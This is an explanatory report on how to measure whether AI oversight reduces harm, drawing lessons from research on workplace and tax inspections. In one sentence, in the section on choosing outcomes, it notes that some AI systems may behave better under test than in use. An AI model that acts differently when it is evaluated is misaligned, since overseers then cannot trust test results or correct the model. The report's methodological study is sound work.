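# Measuring whether AI oversight reduces harm, with lessons from research on inspections

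## What AI oversight is and why its effect is hard to measure

AI oversight is the checking of AI systems, and of the organisations that build or use them, by people outside the teams responsible for those systems. It includes government inspections, private audits and tests of what a model can do. Governments have begun to require such checks and companies have begun to pay for them, mostly because they expect the checks to reduce harm. For example, fewer hiring tools might reject qualified people for bad reasons, or fewer models might help someone break into a hospital's network. It is hard to measure whether the checks have these effects. Regulators face the same problem with inspections of factories, polluters and hospitals, and researchers in those fields have partly solved it by choosing which firms to inspect by lottery, comparing firms just above and just below a cutoff, and sending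 a second team to repeat an auditor's measurements. There are almost no studies of this kind on AI oversight.

An oversight regime is a set of rules under which someone outside the responsible team checks an AI system and can act on the result. An effect study examines whether a regime changes anything. This report doesn't call such a study an "evaluation" because people in AI already use that word for a test of a model, and the result of such a test doesn't show whether testing makes the world safer.

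### Inspection, audit and evaluation

An inspection is a check by a public authority, usually one with power to order changes or impose penalties. The closest equivalent in AI today is probably the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of AI medical tools before they go on sale. This review is not very thorough. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of audit systems across industries, reports that the FDA has largely deferred to the companies' own benchmarks, run on limited, retrospective data.

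An audit is a check against stated criteria by someone other than the party being checked. The auditor is often a private firm, and the company being audited often pays for the audit. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to give investors audited accounts. In the newest AI example, from a few days ago, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) promised the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that it sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

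An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable ones, before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

Writers on the subject do not clearly distinguish between these words. Raji and colleagues, for instance, count the FDA's review as a "third party" audit and note that some people would use the same label for a consultant paid by the company. So it helps to ask who did an "audit", who paid for it, and what the auditor could do about a bad result.

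A second distinction, which matters even more for measurement, is between oversight of the many organisations that use AI and oversight of the few that develop frontier models. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one business function, and counts 1,700 uses of AI in US federal agencies in 2024. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, is an example of oversight of organisations that use AI. The frontier developers are the six companies of the White House pledge and a handful of others. A regulator could learn a good deal by randomly choosing which of thousands of employers to oversee, but very little by doing the same with six developers. The harms that people fear most from those developers also may not have happened yet.

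### What exists in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is broad, but much of it is not yet in operation. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Mökander notes that the European Commission's 2021 draft provided for an independent third party to help assess whether certain high-risk systems comply with the law. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

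In the United States, the first frontier AI laws have come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that centre on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and the Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

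New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), so outside researchers may not see the most obvious data on whether the law works. The state's new oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced an enforcement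 unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

These state laws mostly require companies to describe their own precautions and report their own failures. Outside testing is done separately, in the US government by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. According to Ho and colleagues, its focus has since narrowed toward national security risks and the capabilities of foreign models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a non-profit, also test frontier models. The June order set up pre-release testing, but the rules for it are hard to assess. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised them in August but had not published them. Conner (2026), in *The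 Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal AI bills, none of which Congress has passed. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations. MONITOR would require approval before release, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

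The newness of AI oversight is partly an advantage for studying its effect. Where duties begin in 2027 or 2028, researchers can still record how firms behave beforehand.

### From a check to less harm

A check reduces harm only if several things happen in order. The check has to take place and find a real fault, and the checker has to report the fault truthfully. Someone with both the power and the duty to act on the report has to do so. The fix has to work, and harm has to fall as a result, not just move somewhere else.

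Faults can go unfixed at each step of oversight, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 AI systems are in use and 100 of them have a serious fault. Auditors check 800 systems, including 80 of the faulty ones. They find 60 of the faults and report 45 truthfully. Someone acts on 25 of those reports, and 15 of the fixes work. The overseers could accurately report that auditors completed 800 checks and exposed 45 serious faults, even though 85 of the 100 faults remain. If auditors found all 80 faults within their reach and the success rates of the later steps stayed the same, the number of working fixes would rise only from 15 to 20. If instead someone acted on every fault currently reported, and the same share of fixes worked, it would rise to 27.

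There are real cases of failure at most of these points. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested commercial face recognition systems regularly for years. But before 2019, Raji and colleagues write, it did not measure differences between demographic groups, so it missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. A check that looks for the right thing can still give inconsistent results. In a NIST pilot that Ho and colleagues describe, people who tried out one AI application rated a certain risk at 5.0 out of 10, while expert annotators rated it at 3.6. For another application, the experts saw more risk than the testers did.

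An auditor may not report truthfully if the company chooses and pays it. If the auditor has no powers, the company can ignore its findings. Even a company that responds by patching the model may leave the cause of the harm in place. Mökander takes from safety engineering the lesson that most accidents in engineered systems come from flawed requirements or from the way people handle the system, rather than from a failed component.

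People most often take the last link for granted. Ho and colleagues observe that an audit may confirm that a clinical support tool works as designed but leave open whether patients in the hospital do any better. An employer that drops a biased screening tool may go back to human screeners with the same bias. Oversight can even do harm. Mökander cites a warning from the literature on safety audits that box-ticking may create a false sense of security and so make accidents more likely. He also takes from Michael Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997) the idea that the main function of a financial audit is to produce comfort. That comfort has some value, but an audit can provide it even if every later link fails.

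An oversight regime that finds few faults may still be working, because firms may repair their systems when they expect a check. Neither high nor low counts of checks and findings can therefore show whether oversight works, so a study of its effect has to measure harm itself, or something close to it.

### The missing comparison

A study that measures harm still needs something to compare it with. The effect of an inspection on a firm is the difference between the harm that occurs after the inspection and the harm that would have occurred at the same firm, over the same period, without it. Nobody can observe the second quantity, called the counterfactual, because the firm was in fact inspected. Every method in this field is a way of finding other firms or periods from which to estimate it.

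The obvious substitute for a control group is a comparison with the past, but this can mislead badly. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Colorado of a generative AI assistant for staff who handle benefit claims. The staff liked the tool, and results improved on the historical baseline. But when the researchers compared the results with a control group, they did not find the expected time savings. The trial tested an AI tool, not an oversight regime, but the same mistake is possible when evaluating oversight. If vendors put a better model in a product during the year that an audit law takes effect, errors will fall, and anyone comparing error rates before and after the law will credit it with the model's improvement.

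Two further errors come from how inspectors choose where to go. Raji and colleagues found that public inspections, because of limited capacity, seem more likely to follow a complaint or a rule of thumb about risk than to cover everyone. Inspectors are sensible to go where they expect trouble, but it means inspected firms can't be fairly compared with uninspected ones.

Imagine 1,000 lenders that use AI to decide on loans. A hundred of them run careless systems that would each cause 10 wrongful refusals a year, and the other 900 would each cause 2. The regulator inspects the careless hundred, and inspection works well: refusals there fall from 10 to 7. A researcher who compares the two groups afterwards sees 7 at the inspected lenders and 2 at the rest, and may conclude that inspection is useless or worse. The gap of 5 has two parts:

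observed gap (7 − 2 = 5) = effect of inspection (7 − 10 = −3) + difference in underlying risk (10 − 2 = 8)

The difference in underlying risk is called selection by risk, and here it is large enough to hide the true effect. Researchers can remove some of it by adjusting for a lender's size, product or past record. But the regulator may have acted on a tip from an employee or a bad feeling about a manager, and researchers cannot adjust for reasons that were never recorded.

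Comparing inspected firms with their own earlier records to get around this problem can mislead because of regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose 1,000 identical firms each average 4 incidents a year. Counts vary by chance, and under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts, about 51 firms will have 8 or more incidents in any one year. Those 51 will average about 8.7. If the regulator inspects them and the inspections have no effect, they will still average about 4 the next year, because that is their long-run average. A before-and-after comparison would make it look as if inspection had cut incidents by more than half.

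Real firms differ, so a bad year is partly due to the firm really being worse, and its incidents fall less the next year than they would if all firms were alike. If half of a firm's distance from the average tends to persist from one year to the next, a firm with 8 incidents against an average of 4 should expect 6 the following year, a drop of a quarter without any intervention. This seems especially likely to distort measurements of AI oversight, because scandals prompt so much of it. When a regulator opens an investigation after a cluster of complaints, incidents are likely to fall afterwards even if the investigation has no effect.

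Comparing across firms tends to make good inspections look bad, while comparing over time tends to make useless inspections look good. An advocate and a critic could therefore each take a credible-looking number from the same regulator's files to support their side. Averaging the two numbers would not help, because there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

### How much evidence there is

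Few people have tried to estimate the effect of AI oversight. Mökander wrote in 2023 that few researchers had addressed AI auditing explicitly and fewer still had studied it empirically. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) provide the most useful survey of results in *AI auditing*. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also examined audits by journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They asked whether the audits had consequences, such as a product recall, a redesign, a change in company policy or a new regulation. Only some did, and Birhane, Steed and colleagues call such impact "fairly uncommon".

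That finding comes from a sample that ends before any of the frontier laws above existed. It also covers only the middle of the chain, since a recall or a redesign shows that someone acted but not whether harm fell. There is no counterfactual either, so a company that redesigned its product after an audit might have done so anyway. The academic search covered mainly computing conferences and left out economics and sociology journals, where one would look first for a causal study. Still, the survey by Birhane and colleagues, who include Raji, is a useful corrective because it looked at ordinary audits as well as famous ones. Raji and colleagues list outside investigations of algorithms that led to lawsuits, moratoriums and recalls, and call the impact of this work undeniable. Those cases are real, but people remember them because they led to action, which can give a misleading impression of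 audits in general.

Ho and colleagues compare what the four usual ways of assessing AI can establish: benchmarks, red teaming (in which testers attack a system to expose its flaws), impact assessments and audits. They conclude that none of the four measures a causal effect, because none has a control group. They propose that US agencies use authority they already hold to fill this gap. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and measure results against them. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to list the questions they most need answered and plan studies to answer them, and White House guidance under that Act names randomised trials and close substitutes as the best way to measure impact. Procurement rules let an agency demand a pilot before it buys. On this reading, a federal agency needs no new statute to run a trial of an AI system that it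 uses.

The legal argument is persuasive, but agencies' record in practice is poor. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications in 2024 that affected people's rights, and its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff, but fewer than five work full time on evaluation. Under the 1993 Act, agencies learned to set targets they knew they could meet. Contracts can also obstruct evaluation. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly licensed an AI product whose terms forbade any "test or review" of it.

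Their proposal concerns trials of AI systems, whereas an effect study tests the oversight of those systems. Extending the proposal to effect studies looks easy for a federal regulator, because the 1993 Act defines programme evaluation as an assessment of how far federal programmes achieve their objectives, and an AI regulator in the Commerce Department would presumably run such a programme. State offices in New York and California, and the private auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire, fall outside those federal duties, so any study of their effect would need a separate mandate or funder.

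## Separating the effect of an inspection from the effect of its threat

An inspection regime can change what firms do in two ways. A factory may become safer after an inspector visits and fines it, which is called specific deterrence. Other factories may become safer because their managers think an inspector could come, which is called general deterrence. Most regulators visit only a small fraction of firms, so general deterrence could easily be the larger effect, but a trial that compares inspected firms with uninspected ones can't detect it.

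### When it pays a firm to comply

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. A firm that cares only about money compares the cost of obeying a rule with what it can expect to lose by breaking it. It complies when

cost of complying < chance of inspection × chance of detection × loss if caught

A firm that is caught pays the penalty and bears any damage to its reputation. Suppose a company would have to spend $50,000 a year to keep a hiring tool within the rules. The company has a 1% chance of being inspected each year, an inspector would notice the fault half the time, and the penalty is $1 million. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $5,000 a year, so on average the company saves $45,000 a year by ignoring the rule.

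The expected loss has to rise tenfold before the company even breaks even by complying. Some changes can achieve this and others can't:

| Change | Chance of inspection | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | $1 million | $5,000 |
| Inspectors miss nothing | 1% | 100% | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Ten times as many inspections | 10% | 50% | $1 million | $50,000 |
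| Publicity that costs the firm $9 million | 1% | 50% | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Smaller changes to all three | 4% | 80% | $1.6 million | $51,200 |

Inspectors already catch half the faults here, so better inspectors can at most double the expected loss. A regulator could also make compliance cheaper, for example by supplying a free standard test. The comparison also depends on how long a repair lasts. If the $50,000 paid for a single repair that lasted ten years, the company would compare it with ten years of expected penalties, which also come to about $50,000.

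Real expected penalties can be far smaller. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates US workplace safety. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) reports that OSHA and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections in 2016, among 8 million workplaces, and that the average federal inspection led to a little over $4,600 in penalties. That works out to an expected penalty of about $43 per workplace per year. If managers followed the simple model, they would ignore almost every safety rule that cost them money. Yet compliance rates ranged from 40% to 75% in the studies cited in *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, a 2013 Cochrane review.

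So managers must often comply for other reasons. They may want to avoid hurting people, worry that workers will quit, or believe that inspections are more common than they are. The chance of inspection affects a manager's decision only through the manager's estimate of it, so a regulator can increase deterrence without more inspections by raising that estimate.

Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so testers could inspect all of them. The size of the penalty limits deterrence more than the chance of inspection does. Even if inspection and detection were certain, the RAISE Act's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would not by itself give a company a financial reason to spend more than $1 million on a precaution.

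### Why a trial misses the threat

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms and inspects 100 of them each year, chosen by lottery. Without any regime, each firm would cause 10 incidents a year. The prospect of a visit brings every firm down to 7, and an actual visit brings a firm down to 6. A researcher who compares the two groups finds:

inspected firms (10 − 3 − 1 = 6) − uninspected firms (10 − 3 = 7) = −1

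The threat lowers both numbers by 3, so it doesn't change the difference between them. The regime prevents 3,100 incidents a year: 4 at each of the 100 inspected firms and 3 at each of the other 900. Multiplying the trial result by the 100 visits gives an estimate of only 100. If the threat worked so well that inspectors found nothing left to correct, the trial would show no effect, and a government that abolished inspections because of that result would lose the entire reduction due to the threat.

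Choosing firms to inspect by lottery solves the problem of selection by risk and gives a correct estimate of what a visit adds at the visited firm while the threat of inspection stays in place. It is a mistake to treat that estimate as the effect of the whole regime, which also includes the effect of the threat.

In practice the two effects are hard to separate. An inspection can also influence firms in the comparison group. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* examines OSHA inspections assigned at random between 2001 and 2010, and finds that each extra inspection reduced the rate of injuries involving days off work by 2.2% at other sites of the same company over the following four years. If those sites are in the control group, the measured difference between the groups shrinks further. An inspection may also work partly by changing what managers expect.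 A manager who has just been inspected may expect more inspections, or may decide that the firm's turn is over and relax.

### Varying the threat itself

To measure general deterrence, researchers have to vary the threat of inspection that firms face. One way is to announce different inspection rates in different regions. A regulator might divide a country into 40 regions, choose 20 by lottery, and announce that inspectors will visit 10% of firms in those regions next year and 2% elsewhere. Researchers would then compare harm between the two groups of regions, counting all firms, including those that nobody visits.

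This design works only if managers hear the announcement and believe it, so the regulator must actually make the visits. Researchers also need a measure of harm that doesn't come from the inspections, because inspectors who make five times as many visits will record more violations even if firms behave better. Because the lottery assigns 40 regions rather than thousands of individual firms, chance differences between regions could hide a moderate effect. Even a successful experiment would measure only the effect of raising the chance of inspection from 2% to 10%. Measuring the effect of having any inspections at all would require leaving some regions with none, which few regulators would accept.

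Warning letters are cheaper than inspections, and researchers can assign them firm by firm or person by person. The best-known example is a Danish tax experiment reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The researchers took a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the others. The researchers also tested letters that threatened an audit and stated how likely it was. They could therefore measure the effect of a past audit separately from the effect of a threatened one.

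Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited later reported substantially more income, and infer that the audit had raised people's estimate of the chance of detection. The letters threatening an audit also raised reported income, and those that stated a higher probability of audit had a larger effect. This is good evidence for the deterrence model, because if the letters had worked only by reminding people of their duty, the stated probability should not have mattered.

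The results also depended on who reported the income. Kleven and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing income that people report themselves from income that a third party, such as an employer, reports to the tax authority. Someone whose employer has already reported their salary has little to gain by lying about it, whether or not they receive a letter. The equivalent for AI would be evidence of a system's failures that hospitals or users send directly to the regulator, not through the company that sold the system.

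The Danish design would be harder to run on AI companies. Everyone files a tax return, so the researchers could see how both audited and unaudited people responded. There is no equivalent annual record of the harm an AI system does. Letters also add to any existing threat, so this design, like the regional one, can't show what would happen without the threat. Firms in the same industry also talk to each other, so a letter to one could easily influence another that wasn't sent one.

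### Publicity as a penalty

A regulator can also strengthen the threat by publicising the penalties it has imposed. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not announce this rule, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below the cutoff.

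This meant that two employers with nearly the same penalty could get very different publicity. Johnson used the difference to study their neighbours, defined as workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. When a penalty passed the cutoff, the chance of a press release rose by 26 percentage points, and later inspections of the neighbours found 0.45 fewer violations on average. Because the cutoff changed whether there was a press release in only about a quarter of cases, the effect of an actual release is found by dividing 0.45 by 0.26, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations. Neighbours of employers just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so a release reduced violations by 73%.

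OSHA sees violations only where it inspects, so the result could reflect a change in which workplaces it visited after a press release. Johnson repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and the result changed little. Johnson found no effect at invented cutoffs at other penalty levels, or from press releases about employers in other sectors. There is also some evidence that harm itself fell. Over three years, neighbours of employers above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections triggered by a death or by the hospitalisation of three or more workers. That estimate is barely statistically significant, but it makes it less likely that employers only improved their paperwork.

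*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) estimates that one press release had the same effect as 210 extra inspections. The 2017 draft gave a figure of at least 40, which Johnson warned was probably too low because it ignored workplaces more than 5 kilometres away. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) estimated that similar workplaces within 50 kilometres improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. The finding that publicity deters neighbours looks solid, but the figure of 210 depends heavily on how many neighbours one counts, and it would be unwise to apply it to another industry.

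The draft found improvement only in areas where unions were strong, which is its most interesting result for AI because it suggests why the press releases worked. Johnson's explanation is that workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, so employers try to avoid it. At neighbouring workplaces, the violations described in a release didn't fall more than other violations, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that managers learned from the releases what OSHA was cracking down on. Customers can punish firms too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its violations.

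### Whether inspections need penalties

Other researchers have examined whether inspections work without penalties. For *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) screened 11,947 search results and kept 43 studies. Their employer, the Institute for Work & Health, announced the findings in a release titled *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*. It reports strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and strong evidence that inspections without penalties do not.

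Comparing inspections that led to a penalty with those that didn't doesn't by itself show whether the penalty made the difference, because inspectors don't hand out penalties at random. Suppose they visit 200 factories. Half have an unguarded machine and average 6 injuries a year, and the rest have no faults and average 4. The inspectors fine every factory with an unguarded machine. Each of these installs a guard, and its injuries fall to 4. A researcher would correctly find that inspections with penalties cut injuries by a third and that inspections without penalties had no effect. But the factories that weren't fined had nothing to fix, and the others might have installed the guard after a letter asking them to.

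Fined firms differ from other firms. Johnson notes that OSHA inspectors set a penalty according to the employer's size, the number of workers exposed and the likelihood of a severe accident. Complaints, referrals and serious accidents triggered 34% of all inspections in Johnson's data, but 53% of those with penalties near the press-release cutoff. Some of the fined firms had therefore just had an unusually bad year, and their injuries would probably have fallen anyway through regression to the mean. The bias could run the other way if fined firms tend to have unresponsive managers.

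*OSHA Enforcement*, from the US Labor Department's research clearinghouse, CLEAR, listed ten studies in a version archived in January 2017. CLEAR's reviewers rated nine of them "low causal evidence", including both studies of inspections that ended in penalties or citations. They rated the other study, which used random inspections, "moderate".

A Cochrane review covered much of the same period as Tompa and colleagues but reached much less confident conclusions. Its reviewers found 23 studies, including two randomised trials that together covered 1,414 workplaces. Neither trial found a difference after a year. Two non-randomised studies found fewer injuries or accidents after more than three years, with one estimating a 23% reduction in injuries. The reviewers rated the evidence as low to very low quality and called the effect of fines and penalties uncertain.

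The two reviews differ mainly in what they count as strong evidence. In the Institute for Work & Health's summary of an earlier review in the same series, "strong" meant consistent findings from at least three high-quality studies. Cochrane's reviewers marked studies down for being observational and for ignoring other factors that could affect injuries. On penalties, Cochrane's caution seems more justified. If three studies all compare fined firms with unfined ones, their findings may match because the studies share the same bias.

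Better evidence that penalties matter comes from their effect on other firms. Johnson cites Shimshack and Ward (2005), who studied the US Environmental Protection Agency and found that inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. Because the outcome was measured across the state, the result depends less on anything unusual about the fined plant, although states where fines are common may differ in other ways. A more direct test would be to randomly assign firms with the same minor first violation to receive either a fine or a warning.

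Newer reviews have not settled the question of penalties. In the most recent, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety*, Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) pooled recent studies with older ones and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%). They also report a much smaller pooled result from a 2022 review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, which found 5% lower odds of an accident after three years or more. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment* maps the available research and covers 28 primary studies, most of them non-randomised.

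Individual results still vary widely. *The impact of regulatory workplace safety inspections on workers' compensation claim rates* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2024) matched inspected firms in Alberta with similar uninspected ones. Inspections generally didn't reduce claims. Claims fell by 28% in the second year at transport firms inspected more than once, but rose by 12% in the first year at construction firms. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that building sites became more dangerous, since an inspection might also prompt workers to report more of their injuries.

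Almost all of this research compares inspected firms with uninspected ones, or penalised firms with unpenalised ones, so it concerns specific deterrence. If every firm in a study faces the same threat of inspection, comparing them can't show the threat's effect. The 2016 findings therefore can't confirm that specific deterrence is much more effective than general deterrence, although the president of the Institute for Work & Health said they did. The institute's summary of the earlier review did describe the evidence on threats as "limited to mixed", but that may reflect how seldom anyone has varied the threat.

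### Advisory testing of AI

Several kinds of AI oversight resemble inspection without penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute and METR can report that a model is dangerous, but they can't fine its developer. The auditors promised in the White House pledge presumably won't be able to either. US government testing before release is harder to classify because its rules haven't been published yet.

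If the resemblance holds, the deterrence model predicts that such testing will do little. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) applies a version of the model to companies that sell AI systems. The seller chooses how much to spend on reducing harm and how easy the system will be to audit. The buyer then decides how closely to monitor it. In the worked example, an unprotected system causes harm with probability 0.6. When buyers can't easily switch to another seller and there is no independent audit, the seller meets the visible requirements but lowers the probability of harm only to 0.37. Easier switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding a strong independent audit lowers it to zero.

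That looks like an argument for audits, but the result depends on a penalty. In Burnat and Davidson's equations, the seller's spending on safety is proportional to

size of penalty × (exposure through the seller's and buyer's own evidence + exposure through independent audits)

If the penalty is zero, the product is zero and the probability of harm stays at 0.6, however good the auditor's access is. The one exception in the model is liability for the harm itself, which doesn't depend on an audit. These results come from assumed equations, not measurements, but Burnat and Davidson cite research that found widespread partial compliance with earlier voluntary commitments to the White House.

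The main objection is that publication can itself be a penalty. A developer could lose customers or staff over a damaging test result. Johnson's study makes this plausible, because the press releases had a large effect on firms that had paid no fine. AI developers are also far better known than a typical poultry plant, so journalists would probably cover a bad result without help from the regulator.

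But Johnson's study shows only what publicity adds to a fine, not whether publicity works without sanctions. Every employer in a press release near the cutoff had also received a penalty of roughly $40,000 from an agency that could impose another. The study also suggests that publicity works only when somebody has the power to act on it. A hospital that has built its records system around one company's model may be in much the same position as workers without a union, because it can read about the problem but can't easily leave. Burnat and Davidson make a similar point about buyers who face high switching costs.

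When access is voluntary, publishing test reports could also reduce the number of faults that testers find. A developer that expects a damaging report may decline the test or restrict what the testers see, whereas an employer can't escape a bad press release by refusing to let OSHA in.

Inspections that end without a penalty may seem ineffective partly because inspectors found nothing wrong at those firms. AI testers often do find faults, and a developer may want to fix them for its own reasons, such as avoiding an embarrassing failure after release. Sanctions matter most when the fix is expensive and the harm falls on someone else. Testing without sanctions will therefore probably help with cheap repairs and do much less when safety would require delaying a profitable product.

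A regulator could study part of this among the many companies that sell ordinary AI products. It could give them all the same test, tell a random half in advance that it will publish their results by name, and compare what the two groups fix before and after the test. It could also randomly vary the fine for failing, to find out whether fines have a further effect. The test would have to be compulsory, because otherwise the companies with the most to hide would drop out of the group that faced publication.

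## Choosing an outcome that stands for harm

A study measures repairs if it compares what companies fix after a test, and those repairs may or may not prevent harms such as an injury, a wrongful refusal or a stolen deposit. Researchers often settle for such a proxy because the data cost less to collect, or because harm is rare and hard to see. A bad proxy can ruin an otherwise careful study, since even choosing whom to inspect perfectly at random only shows how inspection changes the outcome the researchers chose to measure.

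### From audits done to people hurt

The usual candidates, with those farthest from harm first, are:

| Outcome | Cost to collect | Who controls the number | How it can improve while harm doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, such as audits completed | Almost nothing | The overseer | Auditors do more audits but look less closely |
| Compliance, such as documents posted or a checklist score | Low | Mostly the firm | The firm improves its paperwork |
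| Test results, such as error gaps between groups or resistance to misuse | Moderate | Whoever chooses the test | The developer tunes the system to the test |
| Incidents reported to a regulator or database | Low for existing reports, high for a full count | Firms, victims and journalists | Fewer people report |
| Measured injury or loss | High, unless someone already records it | Hospitals, banks and insurers | Harm moves to people whom the records don't cover |

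Activity and compliance are appealing outcomes to measure because they respond quickly to a new rule. The number of published safety frameworks will presumably jump when New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January, but this will only show that developers obeyed the publishing rule. A checklist score is a somewhat closer measure of harm if inspectors fill it in on site, as in the Kenyan trial described in the next section, though firms can still learn to do well on the listed items and neglect the rest.

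Test results are more useful because they concern the system itself, but they are still far from measuring harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that illustrate this. In one, AI companies narrowed the error gaps in their systems after an independent audit made the gaps public. In the other, US mines had fewer injuries after their operators had to tell investors how safe the mines were. Both suggest that publicity changes what firms do, but only the mining study counted people who got hurt. The audit result doesn't show whether customers switched to the improved systems or whether fewer people suffered from the errors.

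A system can also do well on tests yet cause harm through the way people use it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Harm appeared more often alongside misuse or failures of deployment and governance than alongside defects in a model. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The detector's error was ordinary, but the harm was serious because nobody checked the alert before police responded. In another case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. A test that scores one reply at a time can miss harm that builds up over a relationship. The coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure, so the proportions are uncertain, but the individual cases are enough to show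 that tests can miss harm. Some systems may also behave better under test than in use, which a later section discusses.

Measured injury may not be the best choice either, because hospital and police records mix harm from AI with harm from everything else. Suppose a regulator inspects half the hospitals in a state, and each half would otherwise have 10,000 unplanned transfers to intensive care a year. AI tools cause 2% of them, and inspection halves that number, so the inspected hospitals have 100 fewer transfers. Chance alone would typically make the two halves differ by about 140 (the square root of 20,000), so the study would probably miss the effect of inspection, even though it halved the transfers caused by AI.

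Counting only the transfers that an AI tool contributed to would solve this. Clinicians who don't know which hospitals the regulator inspected could review the transfers and judge which ones qualify. If they judged correctly, they would find about 200 in one half and 100 in the other, a gap far too large to be chance. Reviewing a random sample would cost less, but still much more than downloading the totals.

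### Why incident counts mislead

Incident reports look like a good compromise because they concern real harm and somebody already collects them. But a count of reports combines three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per use × share reported

Exposure is how much people use the system. Suppose a law makes companies audit an AI product and also makes it easier to report harm:

| | Before the law | After the law |
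|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harms per million uses | 20 | 12 |
| Total harms | 200 | 240 |
| Share reported | 10% | 40% |
| Reports | 20 | 96 |

If use of an AI product doubles after a law passes, harm per use falls by 40%, and the share of harms reported quadruples, then reports rise to 4.8 times their earlier number (2 × 0.6 × 4). A newspaper could truthfully write that reported AI incidents had soared since the law, even though each use is safer. The product still harms 20% more people in total, because use has doubled.

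Whether the rate or the total is the better outcome depends on why use grew. If use would have grown just as much without the law, and the product would have stayed as dangerous as before, there would have been 400 harms (20 million uses at 20 per million), so the law prevented 160. But if the law doubled use, perhaps because an official audit reassured customers, it added 40 harms, which would have to be weighed against what the extra users gained. A study should therefore record exposure as an outcome, not just as a denominator.

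Choosing which firms to inspect by lottery doesn't fix the reporting problem, because an inspection can change how much a firm reports. Suppose two groups of firms would each cause 100 harms without inspections and report 40% of them. Inspections reduce harm in one group to 80, but also lead those firms to keep better records and report 50%. Each group then files 40 reports, and the trial shows no effect. Firms that fear inspectors may instead report less, so reported incidents would fall even if harm did not.

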